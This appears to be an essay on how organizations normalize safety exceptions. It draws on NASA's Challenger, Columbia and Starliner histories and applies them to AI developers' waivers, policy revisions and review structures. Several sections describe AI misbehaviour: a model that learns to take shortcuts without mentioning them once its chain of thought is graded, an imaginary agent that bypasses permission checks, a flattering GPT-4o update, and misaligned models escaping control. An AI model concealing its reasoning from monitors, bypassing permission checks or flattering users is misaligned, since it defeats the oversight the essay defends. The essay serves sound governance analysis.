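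NASA then reduced the number of waivers. Wayne Hale, the shuttle program's deputy manager, said the agency had eliminated "clutter and out-of-date paperwork", and that the remaining waivers would keep managers' attention on real problems. His explanation implies that NASA had kept some waivers after they stopped being useful. Reviewers who must read hundreds of outdated exceptions are more likely to miss one that could destroy the vehicle.

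A sound waiver has five features that would prevent this. The entries below are for an imaginary AI agent that bypasses permission checks more often than its developer's policy allows:

| Feature | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | The agent bypassed checks in 0.3% of test sessions, and the limit is 0.1%. Staff have disabled the tool it used | Later reviewers can find out whether the reason still holds |
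| Owner | A named engineer who must fix the fault | Somebody has the job of closing the waiver |
| Expiry date | 90 days, or the next model if that comes sooner | The limit applies again unless somebody argues for an extension |
| Limit on renewals | One | The developer must then fix the fault, withdraw the agent or change the rule openly |
| Public count | Four waivers open, one of them renewed | Outsiders can see whether exceptions are accumulating |

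Expiry dates limit how many waivers can be open at once. A developer that grants 50 waivers a year and never closes any will have 500 open after ten years. If each waiver lasts a year and staff can renew it once, no more than about 100 can be open at any time.

The limit on renewals matters as much as the date. Before Challenger, Lawrence Mulloy waived the launch constraint on the O-rings for six flights in a row. If only one renewal had been allowed, NASA would have had to repair the joint or openly change the requirement before the third flight. The renewal should also restate the policy's original limit. If the next version of the agent bypasses checks in 0.4% of sessions, that is four times what the policy allows, but it seems like a small increase from the 0.3% that reviewers have already accepted.

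The owner should not be the person who grants the waiver. Warwick reports that the Columbia board wanted an independent engineering authority to take charge of all technical requirements and waivers.

Recording exceptions and policy changes doesn't help if nobody knows that the system has broken a rule. In 2026, AI developers discovered that they had been breaking one of their own rules for several releases.

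### Accidental training on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. Developers read it to catch misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a task. During reinforcement learning, graders reward or penalize a model's attempts at tasks, and several companies try to keep the graders from seeing the CoT. If graders penalize a model for writing "I'll fake the test result", it may stop faking the result, or it may only stop writing about it.

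Google measured the second outcome in a training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally been applied to the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that the model used terms related to cheating 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Features of the model's solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common during training. If those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the model was taking about four times as many shortcuts without mentioning them at the end as at the start (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2). On the same assumption, the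 number of shortcuts it did mention fell by only about 10%, far less than the drop in terminology. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. Exposing the reasoning to the grader is therefore the likely cause, though there was only one run of each kind.

A reviewer who judged this model by how often its reasoning used cheating-related terms would have recorded a large improvement. An exposure of this kind therefore needs a record even when every monitoring result looks good, because it may have damaged the monitoring.

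Other developers have made the same mistake in models they released:

| Developer and models | Extent of the exposure | What is known about its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4 | Not stated | Unknown |
| Anthropic: Opus 4.6, first error | Less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training | Unknown |
| Anthropic: Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | About 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes | Anthropic does not know whether it was significant |
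| OpenAI: GPT-5.4 Thinking, four generations of Instant models and two mini models | 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts at tasks in the affected training | OpenAI found no clear loss |

Anthropic disclosed the 8% error in its April 2026 risk update for Mythos Preview. The error affected operating a computer through its screen, office work and a small set of science and engineering tasks. Anthropic thought it could plausibly have had some effect on the model's ability to reason without showing its reasoning or to keep secrets.

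The Alignment Forum post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* counts this as at least the second independent technical error of its kind at the company. For Opus 4, the cause seems to have been unclear priorities about whether to avoid training against the chain of thought at all. The post argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process after the first error in Opus 4.6, and estimates that building a system to catch most faulty training tasks would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

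The arithmetic supports part of this criticism. A check of 100 random training samples would almost certainly have found an error that affected 8% of the training data, but would have had at most a 1% chance of finding the earlier error, which affected fewer than one sample in 10,000. For small errors, the post suggests an automatic test that changes only the written reasoning and checks whether the reward changes.

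The 8% error could have done harm because, according to Anthropic, the model's reasoning sometimes also reached preference models, which are AI models that score answers. A preference model could easily mark down an openly stated plan to cheat. One reader objected that the error probably did no harm, because a grader checking whether an office task was finished doesn't need the model's reasoning, but this would be persuasive only if simple programs had done all the grading. The post also acknowledges that Anthropic's case for the safety of its models did not depend much on reading their reasoning, so preserving it was not a top priority.

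OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports the same fault in models from GPT-5.1 Instant to GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI already had a policy against grading the reasoning directly. It found the violations with a new automated system, reported that GPT-5.5 was unaffected, and kept the policy.

OpenAI showed a draft to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, and added information that the reviewers said they needed. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* concludes that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the exposure had caused. The graders gave similar scores whether or not they could see the reasoning, and a measure of how well monitors could follow the models stayed fairly constant. But those checks could have missed a small, specific effect.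 If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in one attempt out of 1,000 and received a lower score only then, it could have learned not to mention that goal without changing any broad measure. Redwood estimated perhaps a 3% chance that the models had learned to suppress such mentions.

Google's and OpenAI's results are compatible because Google's penalty targeted the behaviour the model was discussing, whereas the reasoning seems to have had little effect on the scores OpenAI's graders gave. A useful record should therefore include both what the grader was rewarding and how much of the reasoning it was given.

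Once OpenAI had a detector for the fault, it treated repeats as a known type and searched old training runs for every instance. That is better than treating each repeat as a new fault, though by then the fault had passed through several releases. Anthropic's update identifies the 8% error as an exception to its usual practice and lists the other models it affected, but outsiders were the ones who compared the separate errors and concluded that the process was at fault. When a company records each error under its own technical cause, the errors look like unrelated accidents.

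The exposures also show why a waiver that expires when the model is retired may expire too early. Developers train new models partly on the outputs of old ones, and Redwood warns that a later model could inherit habits of concealment from an affected one this way. The record should stay open until somebody has tested every model trained on the affected model's outputs.

### OpenAI's reading of its own framework

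Neither company argued that grading the reasoning was allowed. In February 2026, by contrast, OpenAI and its critics disagreed about what OpenAI's policy required.

OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it classified as having "High" cybersecurity capability. Under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that links dangerous capabilities to safeguards, that classification appeared to require protections against the model itself being misaligned. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards. According to Gallagher, OpenAI conceded on page 29 that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

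OpenAI said in its defence that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, and that it had no robust way to measure that ability. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the text was not ambiguous. No independent body could settle the question before the release.

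Gallagher's account favours the critics, but the rule has a serious flaw even on OpenAI's reading. If it requires the safeguards only when a model has an ability that nobody can measure, the developer may never have to apply them. A cautious developer would assume that the ability is present until a test can rule it out.

The passage on page 29 served partly as a waiver, because it disclosed a possible gap and gave the company's reason. A proper waiver would also have named someone to resolve the ambiguity and set a deadline, which should have been before the next model reached the same threshold. Without these, the favourable reading becomes the precedent for the next release.

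Some ambiguity is unavoidable in a policy about systems that do not exist yet. A developer can keep a written list of its interpretations, recording the date of each and the model that prompted it. If most entries were written in the week of a release and most of those permit the release, the developer may be interpreting the policy to suit its release schedule.

### How company policies have changed

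Rewriting the rule is the most visible way to move it, because outsiders can compare the old and new texts. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, did this for clauses that let a company relax its safeguards because of what a rival has done. Their policy brief comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization in London. The table combines their findings with Gallagher's account of later changes:

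| Date | Policy | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 1.0 | Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", after consulting governments | Starting point |
| December 2023 | OpenAI, first Preparedness Framework | No clause about competitors | Starting point |
| October 2024 | Anthropic, version 2.0 | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent measures | Loosened |
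| February 2025 | Google DeepMind, second framework | Adopting its measures "may depend on" whether others adopt similar ones | Loosened |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, second framework | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them | Loosened, with conditions |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind, third framework | Google removed the February sentence but kept a narrower clause about security | Partly tightened |
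| February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.0 | Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds | Removed |

Anthropic's successive safety policies show why a policy, like a model, needs to be compared with a fixed reference. Version 2.0 replaced a clause about imminent global catastrophe with one about a rival's weaker safeguards. The May 2025 revision kept the new clause, so a reader who compared only those two versions would have found no loosening there. The first and third versions differ much more than any comparison of successive versions suggests.

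A company can also weaken a commitment by leaving it out of the version that has legal force. Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the company's voluntary policy and says it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. An auditor could confirm that Anthropic had followed this document without learning whether it had kept the broader promises in its voluntary policy.

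The companies can reasonably argue that their revisions reflect what they have learned. They wrote their first policies before anyone had operated one, and some of the rules turned out to have bad effects. Holden Karnofsky, for example, complained that the threat of a forced slowdown put pressure on staff to declare models harmless, and a promise that distorts evaluations in this way can be worse than no promise. The policy analyst Dean Ball makes a related argument about legislation. He argues that the technology changes too fast for policymakers to set the best standards now, so a law that leaves room for revision may be stronger.

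But Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, also gave a competitive reason, telling *Time* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Karnofsky's reason for the revision points to learning under the test that Barkett and colleagues propose, while Kaplan's reason for the same revision points to normalization. Two policy writers, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". Their prediction was right about the pause, but it does not explain why Google deleted a permissive sentence in 2025 or why OpenAI attached conditions to its new clause.

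Karnofsky's lesson also did not require dropping the pause, since Anthropic could have separated the evaluation from the decision to stop. Kaplan's reason does explain the removal, and it may be correct, since a less careful company could take the place of one that stops alone. When a company states that argument openly, readers can at least judge it.

A developer can make such judgements easier by keeping a public log that shows each old clause beside its replacement, with the reason and evidence for the change. It should also apply both versions of the policy to its last few releases. If a model fails under the old version but passes under the new one, the revision has lowered the standard, even if the developer did not intend that. The new version should not apply to any model that was already under review when it was written.

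### Marginal risk and rivals' models

The clauses about competitors are based on the idea of marginal risk, which is the risk a new model adds to some baseline, whereas absolute risk is the total. Developers often prefer to estimate marginal risk because catastrophes are rare and their probability is hard to calculate, but an experiment can compare what people achieve with and without a model.

An estimate of a model's marginal risk depends on the baseline used for comparison. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper, distinguishes a pre-AI baseline, which is a world without modern AI systems (for example, one with only the technology of 2023), from a post-AI baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper found that developers' policies were inconsistent about which baseline they used.

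In an example with invented figures, an amateur without AI has a 2% chance of completing a dangerous project. Two companies take turns releasing models, and each model raises that chance by 3 percentage points. Both companies accept an increase of up to 5 points.

| Release | Chance of success | Increase over the best model available | Increase over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, by company A | 5% | 3 points | 3 points |
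| Second, by company B | 8% | 3 points | 6 points |
| Third, by company A | 11% | 3 points | 9 points |
| Sixth, by company B | 20% | 3 points | 18 points |

With a post-AI baseline, both companies approve every release and the amateur's chance rises tenfold, whereas with a pre-AI baseline the second release exceeds the limit. The tenfold rise is bio-creep with a competitor's product as the reference version, and it can happen even if neither company releases a model much worse than its own last one. The workshop paper recommends that developers disclose which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable.

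The pre-AI baseline also has a weakness, because company A cannot remove the danger by withholding its model once company B's is on sale. This is the main argument for clauses about competitors. In the words of Anthropic's policy, "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small" if another company had already passed the threshold without equivalent protection. Safeguards take money and time, and they block some legitimate users. If a criminal can get the same help elsewhere, they add little safety. Biologists sometimes reason this way when they decide whether another laboratory may work with a virus that many already hold, though under much stricter regulation.

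Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organizations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred to this kind of comparison, some only by implication. They were the three in the table above plus Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Meta counts a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". If that is read strictly, the existence of one model could keep an equally dangerous one from being counted as critical, and vice versa.

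To use such a clause properly, a company would have to establish that the rival's model has the dangerous capability, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own would not meaningfully increase the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025, it could not say for certain whether the model had crossed a threshold, and it knows far less about other companies' models. Rivals may also exaggerate what their models can do, or keep some safeguards secret.

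The third fact depends on the type of harm. For deliberate misuse, the total stays the same only if criminals know about the less protected model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. The last condition is the least likely to hold, because models have different strengths.

The argument mostly fails for accidents, because the harm grows with the number of users. Suppose a rival's model gives dangerous medical advice to one in 100,000 of its 10 million users, or 100 people. A more careful company's model gives such advice to one in a million of its 50 million users, or 50 people. If the careful company relaxes its safeguards to match the rival's, 500 of its users will receive dangerous advice, and the total across both companies will rise from 150 to 600.

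Risk also accumulates across misaligned models. If each poorly controlled model has an independent 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2% with two models and about 9.6% with ten. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might exchange code and strategies.

European transport regulators require a new system to be "globally at least as good" as the existing state of the art, so newcomers have to match good practice. The companies' clauses instead use a competitor with weak safeguards as the reference, so one careless developer can lower the standard for everyone, suddenly or by small steps.

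OpenAI's clause has the best protections against this. It applies only if OpenAI can rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also announce the adjustment, share information to support it, and stay "more protective than the other AI developer". In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government to regulate it. These conditions make it harder to weaken safeguards without anyone noticing, but a company that stays only slightly more protective than its worst competitor can still keep lowering its standards as that competitor does.

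A clause that lets a company relax its safeguards because a rival's are weaker is easiest to defend when it covers only deliberate misuse and anyone can already download the rival's model, because nobody can recall that model. In other cases, a company that relies on the clause should have to meet the same conditions as for any other waiver. The clauses that Williams and colleagues quote from Anthropic and OpenAI set no expiry date and do not require the company to restore its safeguards if the rival improves. With an expiry date, the company would have to check every few months whether the rival's safeguards were still as weak as it had claimed.

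## Deciding who approves an update and who must prove what

A developer can demand a reason and an expiry date for every waiver, but somebody must also be willing to refuse one. Two separate choices affect whether anyone will: who bears the burden of proof and how independent the reviewers are. The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. The reviewers' independence depends on who pays them, whom they report to, what they may examine and whether they can stop a release.

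### One test, two decisions

Suppose a policy forbids releasing a model that complies with more than 2% of harmful requests. Reviewers try 1,000 such requests, and the model complies with 17, or 1.7%. With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 1.1% and 2.5% (each a one-sided 95% confidence limit).

| Who must prove what | Evidence needed | Evidence obtained | Decision |
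|---|---|---|---|
| The developer must show that the model meets the limit | Highest plausible rate below 2% | 2.5% | Reject, or test further |
| The reviewers must show that it breaks the limit | Lowest plausible rate above 2% | 1.1% | Approve |

More testing could settle the matter. If the model still complied with 1.7% of about 7,000 requests, that would be enough to show it met the limit.

The burden of proof also affects who benefits from a weak test. With only 100 requests, reviewers who had to prove a violation would need to see at least six harmful answers. They would fail to catch a model with a true rate of 4%, twice the limit, about 79% of the time. If the developer had to prove compliance, 100 requests could never be enough, because even a test with no harmful answers would be consistent with a true rate of 3%. Putting the burden on the developer therefore gives it a reason to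 test thoroughly rather than as little as possible.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted NASA to bear the burden of proof. In an effective safety culture, the Board wrote, "operations must be proved safe, rather than the other way around". It imagined how differently the flight might have gone if one manager had told the engineers, "Prove to me that Columbia has not been harmed."

Barkett and colleagues apply the same principle to staged deployment, in which a developer gives a new model to larger and larger groups of users. If the model moves to the next stage unless somebody demonstrates a failure, the burden of proof falls on people who urge caution. They recommend requiring positive evidence of safety at each stage and separating the people who can halt a release from those who ship it.

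Nobody can prove that a model will never cause harm, so in practice "safe" has to mean that the model meets limits written down beforehand. Even with such limits, a strict burden of proof can leave users exposed to a serious fault in the current model while reviewers test the repair. The developer can often avoid this by returning to an older approved version or switching off the affected tool during the tests. A looser burden is reasonable for a change of tone that the developer can undo within an hour.

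### What the Columbia board recommended

Before Columbia, the shuttle program controlled the schedule, budget, technical requirements and waivers to those requirements. The managers who needed to meet a launch date could therefore also waive a requirement that would delay it. The program decided how much safety work to "buy" from NASA's centers, so the safety staff depended on it for money. At the Johnson Space Center, one official held safety roles for the program, the center and headquarters at once, and ran a pre-launch review in which he had to assess his own work.

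NASA listed 4,222 shuttle items whose failure would destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. Of these, 3,233 had waivers, and more than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without a review.

The Board recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority. It would own the technical standards and be the only body that could grant waivers to them. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies, look for trends and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The power to define anomalies could have mattered a great deal in October 2002, when the program's managers chose not to classify the foam strike as one.

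The Board based the idea on three organizations that it thought handled risk well. Naval Reactors, which runs the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program, had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. SUBSAFE, the Navy's program to prevent submarines from flooding, rarely granted waivers, and its managers needed approval from two separate organizations to adapt a safety requirement. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit research center, independently checked rockets for the US Air Force from the design stage onward and wrote a formal letter when it considered one ready to launch.

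The evidence from these examples is encouraging but not conclusive. The Naval Reactors record is long enough to put the accident rate below about one in 1,800 reactor-years, at 95% confidence, but we can't tell from it how much of that safety came from the separation of powers. Rockets that the Aerospace Corporation had verified failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones. But the two groups may have differed in design, experience and budget, and the figures come from a briefing at one of the corporation's own forums.

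NASA had received similar advice before. After Challenger, the Presidential Commission called for a safety office with direct authority, independent of the programs. NASA created the office but gave it neither that authority nor control of the money. In 1990 government auditors found that safety offices at NASA's centers still got most of their funds from the activities they oversaw. In 2002 a task force suggested giving an independent safety body one of three "keys" to each launch, so that it could stop any launch.

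The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that the vigilance that followed the accident "will inevitably dissipate over time". It wanted changes that would outlast the memory of the accident, and asked NASA to report on them to Congress every year.

### What NASA did with the recommendation

Sean O'Keefe, then NASA's administrator, called the independent authority one of the Board's most difficult organizational recommendations. SpaceNews reported that in 2004 he chose Walter Cantrell, a retired rear admiral, to set it up. NASA gave the authority to individual experts, called technical warrant holders, instead of building a new organization. Their funding came from a headquarters pool, and they did not report to program managers. On questions of human safety, their authority equalled a program manager's, and either side could take a dispute to headquarters.

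In 2006 O'Keefe's successor, Michael Griffin, began replacing the warrant holders with the ordinary chain of command in each center's engineering department. Engineers would set the requirements for safe operation, the program manager would certify that the program had met them, and safety staff would check the manager's compliance. The change gave authority to people who knew the hardware well, but it also placed them closer to the colleagues they might have to oppose.

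NASA kept several parts of the original idea. NASA's *Office of Chief Engineer* describes the present arrangement, and NASA's answers to frequently asked questions about technical authority explain the funding:

| | Columbia board's recommendation | NASA's later arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Form | One independent body | Individuals in engineering, safety and health |
| Waivers | The body alone grants them | Each kind of authority approves waivers to its own requirements |
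| Funding | Directly from headquarters | Independent of the program |
| Chain of authority | Separate from the program | From the administrator through the center directors |
| Responsibility for safety | The authority controls hazards throughout the shuttle's life | The program manager remains responsible for safe conduct |

Early assessments of NASA's wider reforms differed. A NASA-convened panel judged that the agency had completed 12 of the 15 improvements the Board wanted before the next launch. The panel's co-chair, the astronaut Richard Covey, thought NASA was doing a reasonable job of correcting the shuttle's problems (Kestenbaum, 2005).

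Seven other members of the panel were much less satisfied. Crippen, Daniel and colleagues (2005), in *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*, describe how NASA turned mandatory tasks into "goals" when they proved difficult. At a review in February 2005, a senior program manager said that items did not need certification to fly, and nobody at the table objected. The external tank team planned to list gaps in the tank's certification in a "Verification Limitations Document", which it said would remove the need for waivers. Critics had complained for years about the number of shuttle waivers, and the document was a way to reduce that number without meeting more requirements.

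The two assessments are compatible because the panel checked whether NASA had completed particular tasks, while the seven members described how its managers behaved. An organization can complete most of a set of reforms without changing the habits that made them necessary.

### Starliner

A later test of the reforms came in June 2024, when two astronauts flew to the International Space Station on the first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner spacecraft. Thrusters had failed on both earlier flights, which carried no crew. The Space Review's *We failed them* quotes NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, as saying that the investigations of those flights often stopped short of the cause or "accepted the issue as an unexplained anomaly". NASA then accepted the risk of further thruster trouble without establishing whether the thrusters could withstand the heat. Five thrusters failed on the approach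 to the station, and Starliner temporarily lost full control of its movement. The crew and controllers recovered four of them and docked.

A failure went unexplained, officials accepted it, and another flight followed, which is close to the cycle that Vaughan described. The events that followed are more relevant to the Board's remedy, because NASA now had people with formal technical authority.

Engineers and managers argued through the summer about whether the astronauts could safely return in Starliner. NASA later commissioned an independent investigation, which drew on 66 interviews about how the organization had behaved. *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) quotes its finding that program and Boeing leaders seemed ready to accept the risk before they had heard every view. The technical authorities were among the groups who felt that these leaders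 undervalued or ignored them, and one person recalled colleagues asking, "Why bother?" It took "governance intervention" to ensure that engineers analysed more data before NASA decided.

According to The Space Review, some of those involved felt that NASA had to prove Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it was safe. SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) reports that overlapping roles had also left it unclear who had final authority.

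Part of the pressure came from NASA's reasonable goal of having two companies that could carry astronauts, in case one had to stop flying. NASA acknowledged that this goal had influenced engineering decisions. Starliner's astronauts could wait at the station, but some interviewees thought that several leaders were reasoning from their years with the shuttle, when a crew in orbit often had nowhere to wait and no other way home.

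NASA eventually made the cautious choice and landed Starliner empty in September 2024. The astronauts came home the following March in a SpaceX spacecraft. One more thruster failed during Starliner's descent, leaving a single thruster to control one axis of movement. If that thruster had also failed with people aboard, they would have died.

So the remedy only partly lasted. Twenty years after the Columbia report, NASA still had technical authorities with separate funding and power over waivers. When others ignored them, they had a way to make the program reconsider, though they should not have needed it. No one can know how much the formal arrangement contributed, because NASA also had another spacecraft available, an alternative it lacked in 2003. That made it much easier to say no, even though the wish to have two spacecraft had biased the discussion. An AI developer that keeps its previous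 version running gives its reviewers a similar advantage.

### Who approves AI updates

At leading AI developers, people who also answer for the product have usually made the final decision. Under the framework OpenAI published in April 2025, an internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide and the board of directors can reverse them. The policy that Anthropic followed until February 2026 gave the decision to its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to inform the board before going ahead. In both cases the board of directors provides a check, but the company's leaders remain responsible for cost and schedule as well as safety. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted to separate responsibility for safety from responsibility for cost and schedule.

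Outside evaluators can add knowledge and criticism, but they have had little power over whether an update is approved. METR can publish its disagreement with a developer's conclusions but cannot delay a release. Although the UK AI Security Institute is part of the government, it too has relied on developers' cooperation for early access to their models. The EU Code of Practice requires outside testing in some cases but lets the developer decide whether the risk is acceptable. Developers have also let outsiders review how they monitor their own systems. These reviews can expose gaps, but the developer still decides what to do about them.

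Barkett and colleagues want evaluators who have access without needing the developer's cooperation, get their funding from other sources and can publish what they find. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents independently of both the industry and the aviation regulator. Such evaluators would make it harder for a company to keep bad news to itself. But the Board investigates after an accident and does not approve new aircraft, so copying it would not settle who can stop a dangerous update before release.

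Independence is easier to judge when it is divided into parts, since a reviewer can have one without the others:

| Part | How NASA fell short | What an AI developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Programs paid for their own safety oversight | Set aside money for reviews before planning the year's releases |
| Reporting line | One official had to assess his own activities | Have reviewers report to the board of directors |
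| Access | A hands-off contract left NASA knowing too little about Starliner | Give reviewers the model, the raw results and the training records |
| Power to stop | In 2002 no independent safety body could halt a mission | Require the reviewers' signature, and a written explanation to the board for any override |

These powers do little good if the reviewer must prove that a release is dangerous in order to block it. Under that rule, even an independent reviewer will approve the 1.7% model in the earlier example. Requiring proof of safety instead is also weak if the reviewer's manager wants to ship, because the reviewer may be too easily persuaded that the proof is complete.

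### Dissent and anonymous reports

Thiokol's engineers objected the night before Challenger's launch, and their managers overruled them that same night. To give objections more weight, Barkett and colleagues propose that a company record every safety objection, answer it in writing and refer it to someone outside the management chain that wants to ship. Having to answer in writing makes it harder to dismiss a concern for being vague. Under this proposal, OpenAI would have had to explain why its testers' sense that something was off did not justify delaying the GPT-4o update that flattered users.

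NASA's experience suggests that a formal process for dissent is not enough on its own. NASA (2020) announced changes to its process, partly because of an internal study of technical authority. Four years later, one person interviewed about Starliner still compared opposing the leaders' position to "pushing a rock uphill". Such a process helps only people who think it is worth using, and it puts the work on the person who objects.

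According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, leaders at Naval Reactors tell managers that they must critically examine a proposal themselves if nobody offers a minority opinion. An AI developer could similarly refuse to accept a unanimous approval until someone has written the strongest case against the release.

Anonymous reporting has a similar limit, because it depends on someone reading the reports who has the authority to act on them. Aviation has a confidential system through which pilots and others can report mistakes without blame, and Barkett and colleagues recommend one for AI. It should help reveal problems shared by several companies, which no single company would recognize as a pattern. But NASA already had an anonymous safety reporting system before the Columbia accident, and the Board found that people still struggled to get dissenting views up the hierarchy. While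 Columbia was in orbit, engineers who worried about a landing with damaged tires ran simulations "after hours" instead of raising the matter through official channels.

### Premortems, fresh reviewers and rotation

In a premortem, a team imagines that its project has failed and works backwards to explain why. Before an update that gives an AI agent a new tool, for example, reviewers could suppose that the agent has deleted a customer's records and write down the decisions that let this happen. They might notice that everyone had relied on a permission check that nobody had tested with the new tool.

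Barkett and colleagues think this would force a company to state which risks it is tolerating. They cite a 2007 article by the psychologist Gary Klein for the method but offer no evidence that it prevents accidents. It takes little effort, so it is worth trying anyway. A list of possible failures does not show how likely each one is, so the team should turn the most serious ones into tests or written warning signs.

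Reviewers who have never seen earlier versions could also help, because they have not got used to the faults in them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board worried that inspectors placed inside the department they checked would become too familiar with its work. But the Columbia accident also shows that an organization can lose expertise when it replaces people. Boeing had recently moved its analysis of debris damage from California to Houston, and few of the experienced engineers were willing to relocate. A risk assessment in October 2002 had predicted that moves like this would make flights more dangerous. Three months later, newcomers working without their predecessors' guidance used the damage model far outside its valid range and did not ask the more experienced team for help.

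A developer can get some of the benefits of both new and experienced reviewers by controlling the order in which they see the evidence. A new reviewer first judges the update against the written limits, without seeing earlier scores or approvals, and records a verdict. An experienced colleague then explains the history. If the new reviewer finds a result alarming and the colleague finds it normal, the colleague should have to give a reason other than precedent.

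Rotating staff works best when the organization retains their knowledge. Naval Reactors regularly moves senior headquarters staff into field posts, but its director serves for at least eight years and the program records why each technical requirement exists. A new reviewer can then find out what a limit was meant to prevent before agreeing to relax it.

### Cost, delay and outsiders who drift

Independent review takes money and time. After Columbia, NASA spent about two and a half years and at least $1.5 billion preparing to fly again, and Crippen and colleagues could not tell what this had achieved. They thought NASA should have weighed the Board's recommendations against other known risks before promising to carry out all of them. Some of the money might have done more good elsewhere on the shuttle. An approver who sees only one kind of danger can waste effort in the same way, which is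 a reason to let the independent authority set priorities across all the risks.

No outside body could examine every weekly change to a system prompt. A developer can reserve independent approval for full reviews, waivers and changes to the limits, as long as the product team does not decide alone which category an update belongs to. In an emergency, anyone on duty should be able to pause a system or restore an approved version immediately, but restarting the system should require the independent reviewer's approval.

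Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the expertise needed to judge an advanced model builds up inside the companies that make them, so an outsider may miss a fault that an employee would find. In a letter quoted in SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026), Isaacman wrote that NASA's "limited-touch" approach to Starliner had left it without the knowledge to certify the spacecraft confidently. NASA was independent of Boeing but had stayed too far from the engineering. Naval Reactors avoids this problem because its technical authority does detailed engineering work itself, but it is not responsible for the fleet's daily operations.

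Outsiders can also grow used to a problem or miss it. In 1996 an independent advisory panel reviewed NASA's plan to hand much of its shuttle work to a single contractor and found no unacceptable new risks. Three years later, after several close calls, another team warned that cost-cutting was eroding the program's ability to manage risk. The aviation regulator delegated much of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing's own employees. An AI evaluator that depends on a developer's invitation may also hesitate to give a verdict that would end the relationship.

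The safeguards against drift inside a company also work for outside evaluators. These evaluators should judge each update against the original limits, publish their reasons and sometimes hand the review to a different group. If a second evaluator reaches a different verdict from the same evidence, it may be mistaken, but both have reason to look again.
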